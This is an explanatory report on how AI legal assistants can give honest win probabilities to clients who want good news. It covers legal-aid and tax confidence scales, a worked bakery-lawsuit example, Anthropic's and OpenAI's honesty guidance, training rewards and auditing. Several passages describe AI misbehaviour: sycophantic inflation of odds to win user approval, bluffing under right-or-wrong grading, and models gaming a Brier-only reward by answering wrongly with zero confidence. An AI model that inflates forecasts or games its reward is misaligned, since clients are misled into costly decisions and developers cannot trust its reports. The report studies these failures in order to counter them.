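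When an assistant learns which side the user is on, it should sometimes make its forecast less favorable to that user. If only the oven's owner has described the dispute, the assistant should allow for facts that the seller would add. A fair test of whether naming a side changes the forecast would therefore use a case file that both sides accept, so that knowing the user's side adds no information about the case.

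*OptimismBench* (2026) asks models for the probability of good and bad outcomes in short scenarios, which could reveal a general lean toward optimism or pessimism. The scenarios are not lawsuits, and the prompt describes the model as an outside observer of other people's situations, so no user is hoping for a particular answer.

The influences that change so many other answers probably affect legal forecasts too, so a lawyer has good reason to ask about the odds in neutral terms. But the evidence does not justify subtracting a fixed number of points from the odds an assistant gives a hopeful client, because the size of the effect could differ greatly between models, as it did in the experiments on phrasing.

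*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal civil complaints by people without lawyers. Complaints flagged as likely AI-written cited more legal authority than the others, but courts dismissed them more often and ended the cases earlier, and the people who filed them won no more often. One explanation given in the study is sycophancy, since a chatbot that agrees with a litigant can make a weak claim seem worth filing. But the results are only weak evidence of this, because AI also makes filing easier, and people who already believed in weak claims may have filed more of them.

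## Reporting odds and arguments to a client who wants good news

Even an accurate forecast can mislead a client who misunderstands it, or who takes a persuasive argument as a sign of better odds. Some professions already have standard terms for legal prospects, and psychologists have tested how people interpret statements of probability. Those terms and findings help in deciding what an AI legal assistant should tell a client who hopes to hear "you'll win".

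### Existing scales for legal prospects

The government pays for some civil cases in England and Wales, and in many of them the funding depends partly on the chance of success. Under *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013*, the Director of Legal Aid Casework places each of these cases in a band according to that chance. American tax advisers use similar bands to tell clients how likely a tax position is to survive a challenge.

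| Scale | Term | Chance of success | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal aid | Very good | 80% or more | Official |
| Legal aid | Good | 60% to under 80% | Official |
| Legal aid | Moderate | 50% to under 60% | Official |
| Legal aid | Marginal | 45% to under 50% | Official |
| Legal aid | Poor | Under 45% | Official |
| US tax | Will | Nearly certain | Customary |
| US tax | Should | About 60% | Customary |
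| US tax | More likely than not | Over 50% | Official |
| US tax | Substantial authority | About 40% | Customary |
| US tax | Reasonable basis | 20% to 33% | Customary |
| US tax | Not frivolous | 10% to 20% | Customary |

The legal aid regulations also define what the Director has to predict. Success means the outcome that "a reasonable individual would intend to achieve" at a trial or other final hearing. The Director must ignore possible settlements, and must ignore appeals unless the application is for one. The 60% in a "good" rating is therefore the chance of achieving that outcome at a hearing, not the chance of receiving some money.

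Two more categories have no percentage. A case is "unclear" if some identifiable investigation should make a reliable estimate possible. It is "borderline" if disputed law, facts or expert evidence make it impossible to say whether the chance reaches 50%. An assistant could use the same distinction. If it says "I can't estimate this until I see the contract", the client knows to send the contract. If the courts are split and more research won't help, it can say so, and the client can plan for either result.

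The "marginal" band came out of a dispute over the 50% threshold. A High Court judge found the threshold unreasonable and the method of rating prospects unsatisfactory, according to a case report from the law publisher ICLR. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but the government still decided to fund some weaker cases, according to Legal Action Group's *Change to legal aid merits test*. The band is only five percentage points wide, and the US attorneys in the 2010 follow-up study overestimated their chances by seven points on average. An official with the same bias would rate a "poor" case with a 42% chance as "marginal".

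In US tax practice, confidence terms help determine who pays penalties. Under the Treasury regulation in eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, a taxpayer who substantially understates a tax bill can owe an extra 20% of the shortfall. A position with "substantial authority" ordinarily doesn't count toward the understatement. To meet that standard, the legal support for a position must be strong relative to the authorities against it. The standard is less strict than "more likely than not", but according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*, it has no official percentage. Annette Smith writes in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that "should" does not come directly from the tax code or regulations.

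The odds customarily assigned to "reasonable basis" vary even within one law firm. Wood LLP's *Seven Reasons* puts them at roughly 20% or 25%, while its *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* puts them at about one in three. A client who reads only the term can't tell which figure the adviser meant.

When rating a position, tax advisers must weigh the legal authorities that contradict it and may not count the chance that nobody audits the return. Any legal forecast should also weigh contrary authorities. Ignoring the chance that nobody contests a claim makes sense when rating a legal argument, but a forecast of who will win a lawsuit has to include the chance that the defendant never responds. An assistant should therefore make clear whether it is rating the argument or predicting the result.

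Companies also classify the lawsuits against them by likelihood of loss when they prepare their accounts. Under US accounting standards, a company records a loss that is "probable" and that it can estimate, and generally discloses, without recording, one that is only "reasonably possible". The US standards define "probable" as likely, without giving a percentage, while the international standard, IAS 37, defines it as more likely than not. American lawyers use the word even more sparingly when they report to a client's auditors, under a 1975 ABA policy that reserves it for cases in which the client has only a slight chance of defending itself successfully. Lawyers might therefore truthfully tell a company with a 60% chance of losing that a loss is not "probable".

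### How people read stated odds

Ordinary readers also differ from experts over what such words mean. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probabilities the panel's statements conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, and the gap shrank when a numerical range appeared beside the words. If clients read legal advice the same way, a client told that success is "very unlikely" will overestimate the chance. Clients with money at stake may also read the words more hopefully than people reading about the climate, which is another reason to give the number.

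People may rely on an AI less when it admits uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

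Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in a 2025 study that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. A long, encouraging explanation after a low estimate may therefore lead the client to think the odds are much better than the estimate.

Telling clients that advice comes from an AI may not make them more careful. In three experiments published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues gave 288 laypeople legal advice written by lawyers and by a language model. People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and people who knew it were about equally willing to act on either. Participants could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance, so they did not prefer the model's advice just because they couldn't recognize it. The experiments did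 not test whether the advice was right.

### What a sound answer contains

The bakery owner with the failed oven wants $150,000 in lost profits, which a clause in the printed contract rules out. The table shows what an assistant might tell the owner. The figures are invented.

| Part of the answer | For the bakery |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A judgment for lost profits at trial, before any appeal |
| Base rate | In 40 decided cases on similar clauses in this state, the buyer won 6 (15%) |
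| Adjustments | Up, because the leading precedent involved a negotiated contract and this one was a printed form; down, because courts in two other states have rejected that distinction |
| Estimate | About 20%; further research could plausibly move it to anywhere from 10% to 30% |
| What would change it | Evidence that the seller promised to cover lost business, or that the owner negotiated the clause |
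| The seller's best case | The state's supreme court has enforced a similar clause, and the owner runs a business and signed the contract |

Each part guards against a misunderstanding. Without the defined outcome, the owner might think 20% was the chance of getting any money, including a settlement. The base rate lets a lawyer check where the estimate started. With only 40 cases, the long-run rate could easily be from 7% to 29%, which is one reason for the wide range. The cases also leave out disputes that settled.

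The answer should connect the estimate to the decision. A trial would cost $40,000, so the owner needs about a 27% chance of winning $150,000 to break even on average. The 20% estimate is below that, but the top of the range is above it, so a few hours of further research could be worth paying for.

An assistant can also show how it reached the estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that the judge will refuse to enforce the clause, and an 80% chance that the bakery will then prove the rest of its case. Multiplied together, these give a 20% chance of winning. The owner can see that the clause is the main problem, and that better evidence about the oven would help only a little.

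### When the client asks for a higher figure

Suppose the owner objects that 20% can't be right because the oven failed in its first week and it's obvious who was at fault. The assistant replies that it has already assumed the bakery will probably prove the oven was defective. The clause would still apply to a defective oven, so the estimate stays at 20%.

The owner then says a friend who practices law thinks the chance is at least 50%. An informed opinion can be evidence, so the assistant asks for the friend's reasons. It turns out the friend has heard only the owner's side and hasn't read the supreme court's decision. The assistant keeps its estimate at 20% and offers to look at any case the friend thinks it has missed.

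"Just give me the most optimistic number you can honestly give," the owner writes. The assistant could answer "80%", its estimate if the judge refuses to enforce the clause. But the owner might repeat that figure to a business partner without the condition. A better answer is "You'd have about an 80% chance if we got past the clause, but there's only about a 25% chance of that, so your overall chance is still about 20%."

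Now the owner mentions an email the salesperson sent before the sale: "If it breaks down in the first month, we'll cover your lost business." Because this new fact bears directly on the clause, the assistant says it could raise the chance of getting past the clause to 50%, and the overall chance to 40%, unless the contract says it replaces all earlier promises. It asks the owner to check before relying on the higher figure. The owner finds that provision on the last page. The assistant puts the chance of getting past the clause at 30% and the overall chance at 24%.

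The owner is disappointed but still wants to fight, and asks for the strongest case the bakery can make. The assistant writes it under the heading "Arguments for your side (not a forecast)". The first argument is that the precedent covers only negotiated contracts. Beneath it, the assistant adds a note, for the owner and not the judge, that courts in two other states have rejected this argument. The second argument relies on the salesperson's promise, with a note about the sentence on the last page. The third is that the precedent is wrong, with a note that this may help only if the owner pays for an appeal.

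The estimate is still 24% after the assistant writes the arguments, because the assistant had already considered them when it made the estimate. If it had found an overlooked precedent while drafting, it should have changed the estimate and explained why. At 24%, the owner would lose $4,000 on average by going to trial.

The assistant doesn't have to repeat the estimate in every message. But if the owner later writes "since we'll probably win, should I turn down the $12,000 offer?", it should correct the mistake before answering.

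### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has, so telling the owner 10% to be on the safe side would be wrong too. It also rules out misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would include quoting the 80% without its condition.

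The document calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. A company that builds a legal product on Claude may still instruct it not to answer certain questions. Claude could therefore tell the owner "I can't give odds in this service", but it would be dishonest to say "every case is different" to avoid upsetting them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized the new version around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage from the new version that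 criticizes models that aim for immediate approval. Under that passage, a model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user. An assistant that followed it would tell the owner about the poor odds and the $40,000 cost, then help with the lawsuit if the owner went ahead.

Anthropic's document separates sincere assertions from "performative" ones, which both speaker and listener know are not the speaker's own view. It explicitly classes a persuasive essay written on request as performative, so the essay is not a lie, and Claude may add a note saying so. OpenAI's Spec lets users direct the model's work within set limits, which also leaves room for an advocate's brief.

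The two companies differ more on how firmly the honesty rules bind. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule for Claude's sincere statements. OpenAI ranks its instructions, and a user can explicitly override those at "user level". In the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules against lying and sycophancy were at this level, and expressing uncertainty was a guideline, which is a weaker default. This flexibility is useful for fiction and role-play, but it is unclear whether a client who writes "stop hedging and tell me I'll win" is overriding a rule or just hoping for good news. Anthropic's document leaves a similar gap, because a user may ask Claude to play a role or even to lie. In a legal matter, an assistant should treat a message like the client's as a request for encouragement, unless the user clearly asks for a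 performance, and should leave the forecast unchanged.

A brief can also reach someone who doesn't know it is advocacy. For example, the owner might ask for a one-page assessment to show a business partner, with the chance stated as 50%. The partner, unlike the owner, wouldn't know that the figure is false. Anthropic handles requests to deceive other people mainly through its rules on avoiding harm. A false assessment could cost the partner money, so the assistant should refuse to write it, and could offer an accurate one.

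These documents describe what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. Anthropic acknowledges this on the web page where it publishes the constitution. In OpenAI's own tests, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates with the Model Spec in the mid-to-high 80 percent range. That figure covers many kinds of behavior, so it doesn't show how often a model would stick to a 20% estimate under pressure.

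### Objections to giving a number

Some lawyers avoid percentages because "63%" suggests a precision that nobody has. Terms such as "reasonable basis" only hide the uncertainty. Rounding to the nearest 10% largely solves the problem. It moves an estimate by at most five points, which would worsen the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast by no more than 0.0025. Rounding can matter when an estimate is close to the break-even point, and the assistant should then tell the client that the decision could go either way.

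A number can also become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich and colleagues, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding a sentence in a hypothetical theft case, and those who rolled a higher number gave longer sentences. If a dice roll can influence professionals, an assistant's early guess could easily influence a client or lawyer. Lawyers can protect themselves by writing down their own estimate before they see the assistant's. Clients are harder to protect, but withholding the odds would leave them with other anchors, such as the $150,000 they hoped for or a friend's guess of 50%.

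Negotiators worry that an honest forecast will weaken their position. The bakery may get a better offer if the seller believes it is ready for trial, and an owner who has just read "24%" may find it hard to seem confident. Keeping the forecast out of the letter to the seller avoids much of this problem. The letter can present the bakery's best arguments, while the owner uses the forecast privately to decide the lowest acceptable offer. Overconfidence also did not seem to help the law students in the practice appeals described earlier.

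Keeping the forecast private may get harder if prediction tools become very accurate. The economist Joshua Gans has analyzed what happens when an AI prediction can settle most of the uncertainty about a trial. A party with a favorable prediction will show it to the other side, so the other side can infer that a party that keeps quiet got a bad one. Present tools leave too much uncertainty for the other side to infer this from silence, and a party may also be silent because it never bought a prediction.

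A written forecast could also fall into the opponent's hands. Leaving out the weaknesses would reduce the harm if that happened, but it would make the forecast useless for deciding whether to sue. An article in Tax Notes considers the similar worry that a tax opinion might set out the government's case too well, but concludes that an opinion is of little use if it only tells clients what they want to hear. A client worried about disclosure should ask a lawyer how to keep the assessment confidential before typing the facts into a chatbot.

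The hardest objection is that honest odds will discourage people with good claims. The assistant can partly address this by giving odds for each legal route and looking for other routes before calling a claim hopeless. The injured worker in the DLawBench interviews had the wrong theory about the settlement agreement, but still persuaded a court to revoke it on another ground. The assistant should also separate the chance of winning from whether the case is worth fighting. A tenant facing eviction may reasonably fight a case with a 30% chance of winning, because losing the home would be so harmful.

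Claims that could change the law are harder. Stiglitz argues that courts need chances to revisit old decisions, and that heavy reliance on predictions could deprive them of the necessary cases. A model trained on past rulings will give a low chance to a claim that requires a court to depart from them. The estimate may be right, but most of the benefit of winning would go to people who are not paying for the case. If the bakery spent $40,000 on a 5% chance of overturning the precedent, it would lose $32,500 on average, even if a win would save other small businesses millions.

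English legal aid can fund a borderline or marginal claim against a public body if the case has significant wider public interest, is of overwhelming importance to the client, or concerns a breach of human rights. A case with a 20% chance of success is classed as "poor", so it would not qualify. An assistant can tell the client that a claim might change the law and suggest organizations that support test cases, but it can't provide the funding or representation clients lose when funders and law firms use the same forecasts to turn such claims away.

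## Training experiments that reward honest probabilities

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec call for honest forecasts, but a model's behavior also depends on what its training rewarded. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If bluffing or flattery scores well, the model will do more of it, regardless of its written instructions.

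### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards bluffing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with only a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns nothing, so students score higher on average if they always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade answers this way.

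Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but declining earns no credit in an accuracy score.

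Their remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with a probability *c* of being correct then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}, \text{ which is above zero only if } c > t.$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, and the 2026 version has the right figure.) An answer that is 80% likely to be correct scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer that is 60% likely to be correct scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should say "I don't know", which scores zero.

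Telling a model that wrong answers lose points does not by itself stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. On one hard test, taken from the logic section of the law school admission exam, they got 58.6% right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training that rewarded the open model Qwen3-8B only for correct answers raised its average confidence on contest mathematics from about 88% to over 98% and increased its overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero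 and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so buyers can't easily check for overconfidence.

### How a client's approval distorts a forecast

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a client may well rate "60%" above "45%". Suppose the reward for stating a probability *p* is minus the Brier score plus *b* times *p*, where *b* represents how much clients like high numbers. If the true chance of winning is *q*, the expected reward and its slope are

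$$E(p) = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q) + bp$$

$$E'(p) = -2(p-q) + b, \text{ which is zero at } p = q + \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

With *b* = 0.3, the best report is 15 percentage points too high, so a true 45% becomes 60%, and anything above 85% becomes 100%. The plaintiff described earlier should accept an $80,000 offer unless the chance of winning is above 55%, so a report of 60% instead of 45% would lead them to reject the offer and go to trial.

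An evaluator could easily miss the inflation, because adding 15 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0225. The same change raises the approval bonus by 0.045. Giving the Brier score three times as much weight would cut the inflation to five points, but some would remain as long as higher numbers earned more approval. A developer could avoid this by having people rate the explanation with the number hidden. Rewarding a kind tone would then do little harm, provided the explanation did not hint at better odds.

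This derivation shows what such a reward would encourage, but nobody appears to have measured *b* for legal clients. In the closest experiment, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. The model's ECE on 1,000 exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance and is much smaller than the title suggests. However, the training was short, and the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations beforehand. Sahoo also measured confidence using the model's internal probabilities for each answer option. Those might stay the same in a model trained to please, even if it states a higher number to the user.

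### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and the probability that it was correct. The reward was one point for a correct answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated probability. An answer given with 70% confidence earned 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 if it was right and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 if it was wrong.

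The point for correctness prevents a form of cheating. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score of zero. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would average −0.21. With the extra point, an honest answer that has a probability *p* of being right averages *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right always score higher on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models cheat this way on some questions when the reward allows it. It also proved that the protection fails if the Brier score counts for more than the correctness point.

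Damani and colleagues' reward also follows from the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a grader picks the threshold *t* at random, with probability density 2(1 − *t*), and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Averaged over the thresholds, a right answer with confidence *c* scores 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one scores −*c*², the same as in their reward.

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often had to answer with incomplete information. The table compares results on HotpotQA with results on six other tests, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

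| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated miscalibration on the original task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward. In a second experiment, on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with the Brier reward and 0.26 without it.

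Later experiments found drawbacks that this one did not. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, existing calibration methods made Qwen3-8B less accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three such methods, including Damani and colleagues', improved the Brier score and ECE during training but worsened AUROC. The models had settled on a few confidence values, which made it hard to separate strong answers from weak ones. Supervised training beforehand doubled the number of different confidence values the models tried per question and improved all three measures without reducing accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) differs in also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

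A developer of a legal assistant should therefore check both ECE and AUROC during training. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overstatement more than understatement, which made models more cautious. This caution could offset some flattery but also discourage clients with good claims.

### Training on questions that time has answered

In those experiments, the model estimated the probability that its own answer was correct. Predicting a lawsuit is more like the task in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The model saw news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier score. The reward needed no separate point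 for correctness because the model could not choose the event. A legal assistant would need the same restriction. If it could define "winning", it could choose a goal that was certain to succeed or fail, much as the attorneys in the follow-up study could choose easy goals.

The researchers later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the results on 1,265 Polymarket questions with forecast dates after every training question had ended:

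| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained model, a different training method | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training clearly improved the Brier score, and a small model outperformed a much larger one, though it still performed well below the market. Three of the five researchers worked for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the extra questions, so an independent replication would be useful.

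Small choices in the training procedure also mattered a lot. A standard method rescales the rewards for each question, which shrinks the penalty for rare, severe mistakes. With rescaling, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without it, and many of the rescaled model's forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers also showed each question only once, in date order, because a second pass led the model to memorize results.

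A single outcome can reward the wrong forecast. If a claim with a 20% chance of winning does win, a forecast of 90% scores better than the correct forecast of 20%. The correct forecast scores best over many similar claims, but a model trained on too few may learn to explain lucky wins as if they had been likely. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, warns about this after-the-fact reasoning.

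*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked results by training on questions that are still open. The model makes a forecast and receives a reward once the event is decided. After eight days of daily training, forecasts improved on a set of 500 questions. A developer who used this method for lawsuits would wait years for most of the rewards.

### New subjects and later training

Calibration only partly carries over to new subjects. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training with the Brier reward cut calibration error on other subjects from 0.40 to 0.21, while training only for correctness increased it. The model trained on mathematics did slightly worse, at 0.25. An average error of 21 percentage points is still too large for settlement advice. Some models also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. None of the new subjects was litigation, so a developer cannot assume that a model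 calibrated on trivia will be calibrated on contract claims.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model for calibration, then trained it on user preferences, and measured calibration again. Sahoo started from an ordinary model, so that result does not settle whether calibration would survive preference training. Two other findings suggest it would suffer some damage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that training on human ratings makes models less calibrated even when accuracy improves. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that confidence scores can become considerably less reliable after a single additional pass through the training data.

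The damage to calibration may also be reversible. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on examples with known answers restored good calibration in a Qwen3-4B model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A developer of a legal assistant could therefore put calibration training last, and should measure calibration again after any later update.

### A training set for legal forecasts

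Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to predict judgments. *ReGal* (2025) rewarded a model for matching the outcomes of Indian cases. *JPO* (2026) used Chinese criminal cases and rewarded legal correctness, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps. *LegalEvolver* (2026) rewarded correct statutes, charges and prison terms. These rewards teach a model to pick the right answer, which could make it overconfident, as right-or-wrong grading does in other fields.

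A training set for honest forecasts would start with dated case files. For each lawsuit, the developer picks a date and removes everything filed afterward. One date per lawsuit is enough, and it keeps cases with long files from dominating the training. If the assistant can search for more material, the search needs the same cutoff. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a Social Security appeal with a cutoff of June 4, 2018. Under a method called a temporal hint, three of the model's six pieces of evidence dated from after the cutoff. Those three pieces described courts ruling against the claimant, although the recorded outcome was a win, so the leaked information was also misleading.

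Next, the developer records whether each case ended in a win, a loss or a settlement. The assistant gives a probability for each, and its penalty is the sum of the three squared errors. If it gives a win 20%, a loss 30% and a settlement 50%, and the case settles, the penalty is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38. If it had more optimistically given a win 50%, a loss 20% and a settlement 30%, the penalty would be 0.78. This score also rewards honesty, but a bonus for good news would distort it too. With *b* = 0.3, the assistant would score best by adding ten percentage points to its honest probability of a win and subtracting five each from those of a loss and a settlement. The developer also has to relabel settlements that the court recorded only as dismissals.

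The developer then trains on older cases and tests on newer ones. Splitting cases by filing date can leak information, because a lawsuit filed in 2015 may end in 2021 and reveal how courts treated an issue that a test forecast from 2019 is supposed to predict. Turtel and colleagues prevent this with a stricter rule that every training question must end before the first test forecast. Recent cases can also bias the data. If the records stop in 2022, the only lawsuits filed in 2021 with known results are those that ended quickly, often by default or early dismissal. Using only years in which nearly all cases have ended avoids that bias, but a current language model may have read about those older results during its original training. A developer who wants both recent cases and unseen results has to record forecasts now and wait for the cases to end.

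Choosing training cases by difficulty would also distort the probabilities. *LegalEvolver* keeps training the model on cases it still gets wrong after several attempts, which makes sense for improving accuracy. But if 80% of claims of a certain type fail and the model already predicts most of those failures, wins will be overrepresented in the remaining cases. A model trained on them would overestimate how often such claims succeed.

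Finally, the assistant sees each file twice, once with a user who claims to be the plaintiff and once with a user who claims to be the defendant. Both versions ask for the plaintiff's chance of winning, so the answers should match. Suppose the true chance is 45% and each side rewards good news with *b* = 0.3. The assistant would maximize its reward by telling the plaintiff 60% and the defendant 30%. If the developer also subtracts the squared gap between the two answers from the combined reward, the best answers become 50% and 40%. The penalty reduces flattery but does not remove it, and it does not correct an error that is the same for both sides. It is also suitable only for complete files that both sides accept.

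| Step | Work on legal data |
|---|---|
| Remove later documents | Done by Lera and colleagues for US civil cases |
| Forecast a win, a loss or a settlement | Done by Lera and colleagues with decision trees |
| Test on newer cases | Done by Lera and colleagues, using filing dates |
| Reward a language model for correct judgments | Done in *ReGal*, *JPO* and *LegalEvolver* |
| Reward a language model for honest probabilities about lawsuits | Proposal |
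| Show the same file from both sides | Proposal |
| Hide the number from people who rate the answer | Proposal |

### Cheap corrections after training

A developer can also correct the model's probabilities without changing the model. If clients win 45% of the cases that the assistant rates at about 60%, the software can show 45% instead. This requires only a record of past forecasts and results, so a company could do it for a model it cannot retrain.

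*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that temperature scaling, a widely used method, often works better than related techniques applied during training. But it can't move a forecast across 50%, so it can't turn the 60% in this example into 45%. The correction must also be able to shift forecasts up or down.

Sahoo fitted a more flexible method on 200 exam questions and tested it on 800 others. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model and from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to agree with users. Sahoo interprets the remaining 0.042 as lasting damage from that training, because a third model, trained on ordinary trivia, reached 0.037. This is weak evidence of damage, since the original model's ECE was higher than both.

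Corrections are less reliable on unfamiliar material. Damani and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the internal signals of the model trained only for correctness. The resulting probabilities had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on other subjects, where the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.21. The second model in their comparison had an ECE of 0.24 on those subjects, but running two models takes more computation. A law firm that corrected its forecasts using contract cases would need to check the correction again before applying it to injury claims.

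A correction based on the average error also fails when the assistant inflates its forecasts more for some users than for others. Suppose it adds 25 percentage points for hopeful clients and five for neutral ones, and the firm has equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average of 15 leaves forecasts ten points too high for hopeful clients and ten points too low for neutral ones. The firm could request every forecast in the same neutral wording, whatever the client has written, and fit the correction to those forecasts. This costs far less than retraining, so it makes sense to try it first.

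## Auditing an assistant in use

A firm can correct an assistant's odds only if it has a record of past forecasts and their results. An audit creates that record and checks the stated probabilities against the results. A law firm could audit the assistant on its own cases, an insurer could audit it on its claims, and a court or regulator could audit a product that many litigants use.

### Recording forecasts before the result

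The auditor saves each forecast on the day the assistant makes it. For the bakery owner's claim over the failed oven, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and time | March 3, 10:14 a.m. |
| Model | Exact version and settings, including whether it could search the web |
| Input | The full prompt and every document supplied |
| Outcome | How the case ends in the trial court; any award for lost profits counts as a win |
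| Forecast | Win 12%, loss 48%, settlement 40% |
| Base rate, from earlier cases | Win 9%, loss 51%, settlement 40% |

The 12% is consistent with the 20% chance of winning at trial that the owner heard earlier, since 60 cases in 100 would not settle and 20% of 60 is 12. The version matters because a company can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. The auditor can give an outside party a digital fingerprint of the log each day, to prove later that nobody edited the log.

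The log should include every case, because lawyers who choose which forecasts to record may pick the ones that look sensible. If a client asks for the odds five times, a rule set in advance should determine which answer counts. The log should also include refusals, since an assistant can look accurate by answering only easy questions. If the assistant refers uncertain cases to a lawyer, like the conformal prediction system Saka tested, the auditor should also count the referrals that turned out to be unnecessary.

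Forecasts can also change what happens. A client who hears that the chance of winning is 12% may drop the case, and then nobody learns how it would have ended. A firm can reduce this problem by having the assistant forecast every new case and keeping the forecasts hidden until the case ends, while its lawyers advise clients as usual.

Once the cases are decided, the auditor compares the assistant's Brier score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Suppose a firm's clients win 40% of 200 tried contract cases, the same share as in earlier years. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.24. An assistant that scores 0.21 has reduced that error by 12.5%. A score of 0.25 would be worse than always predicting a 40% chance of winning.

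### How many resolved cases it takes

Suppose clients win only 60% of the cases that the assistant rates at 70%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the error, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the 70% is right. If $p_0$ is the stated probability and $p_1$ the true one, the usual approximation for the number of cases is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.898 + 0.412}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 172$$

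All 172 cases have to come from the 70% band. Smaller errors take many more:

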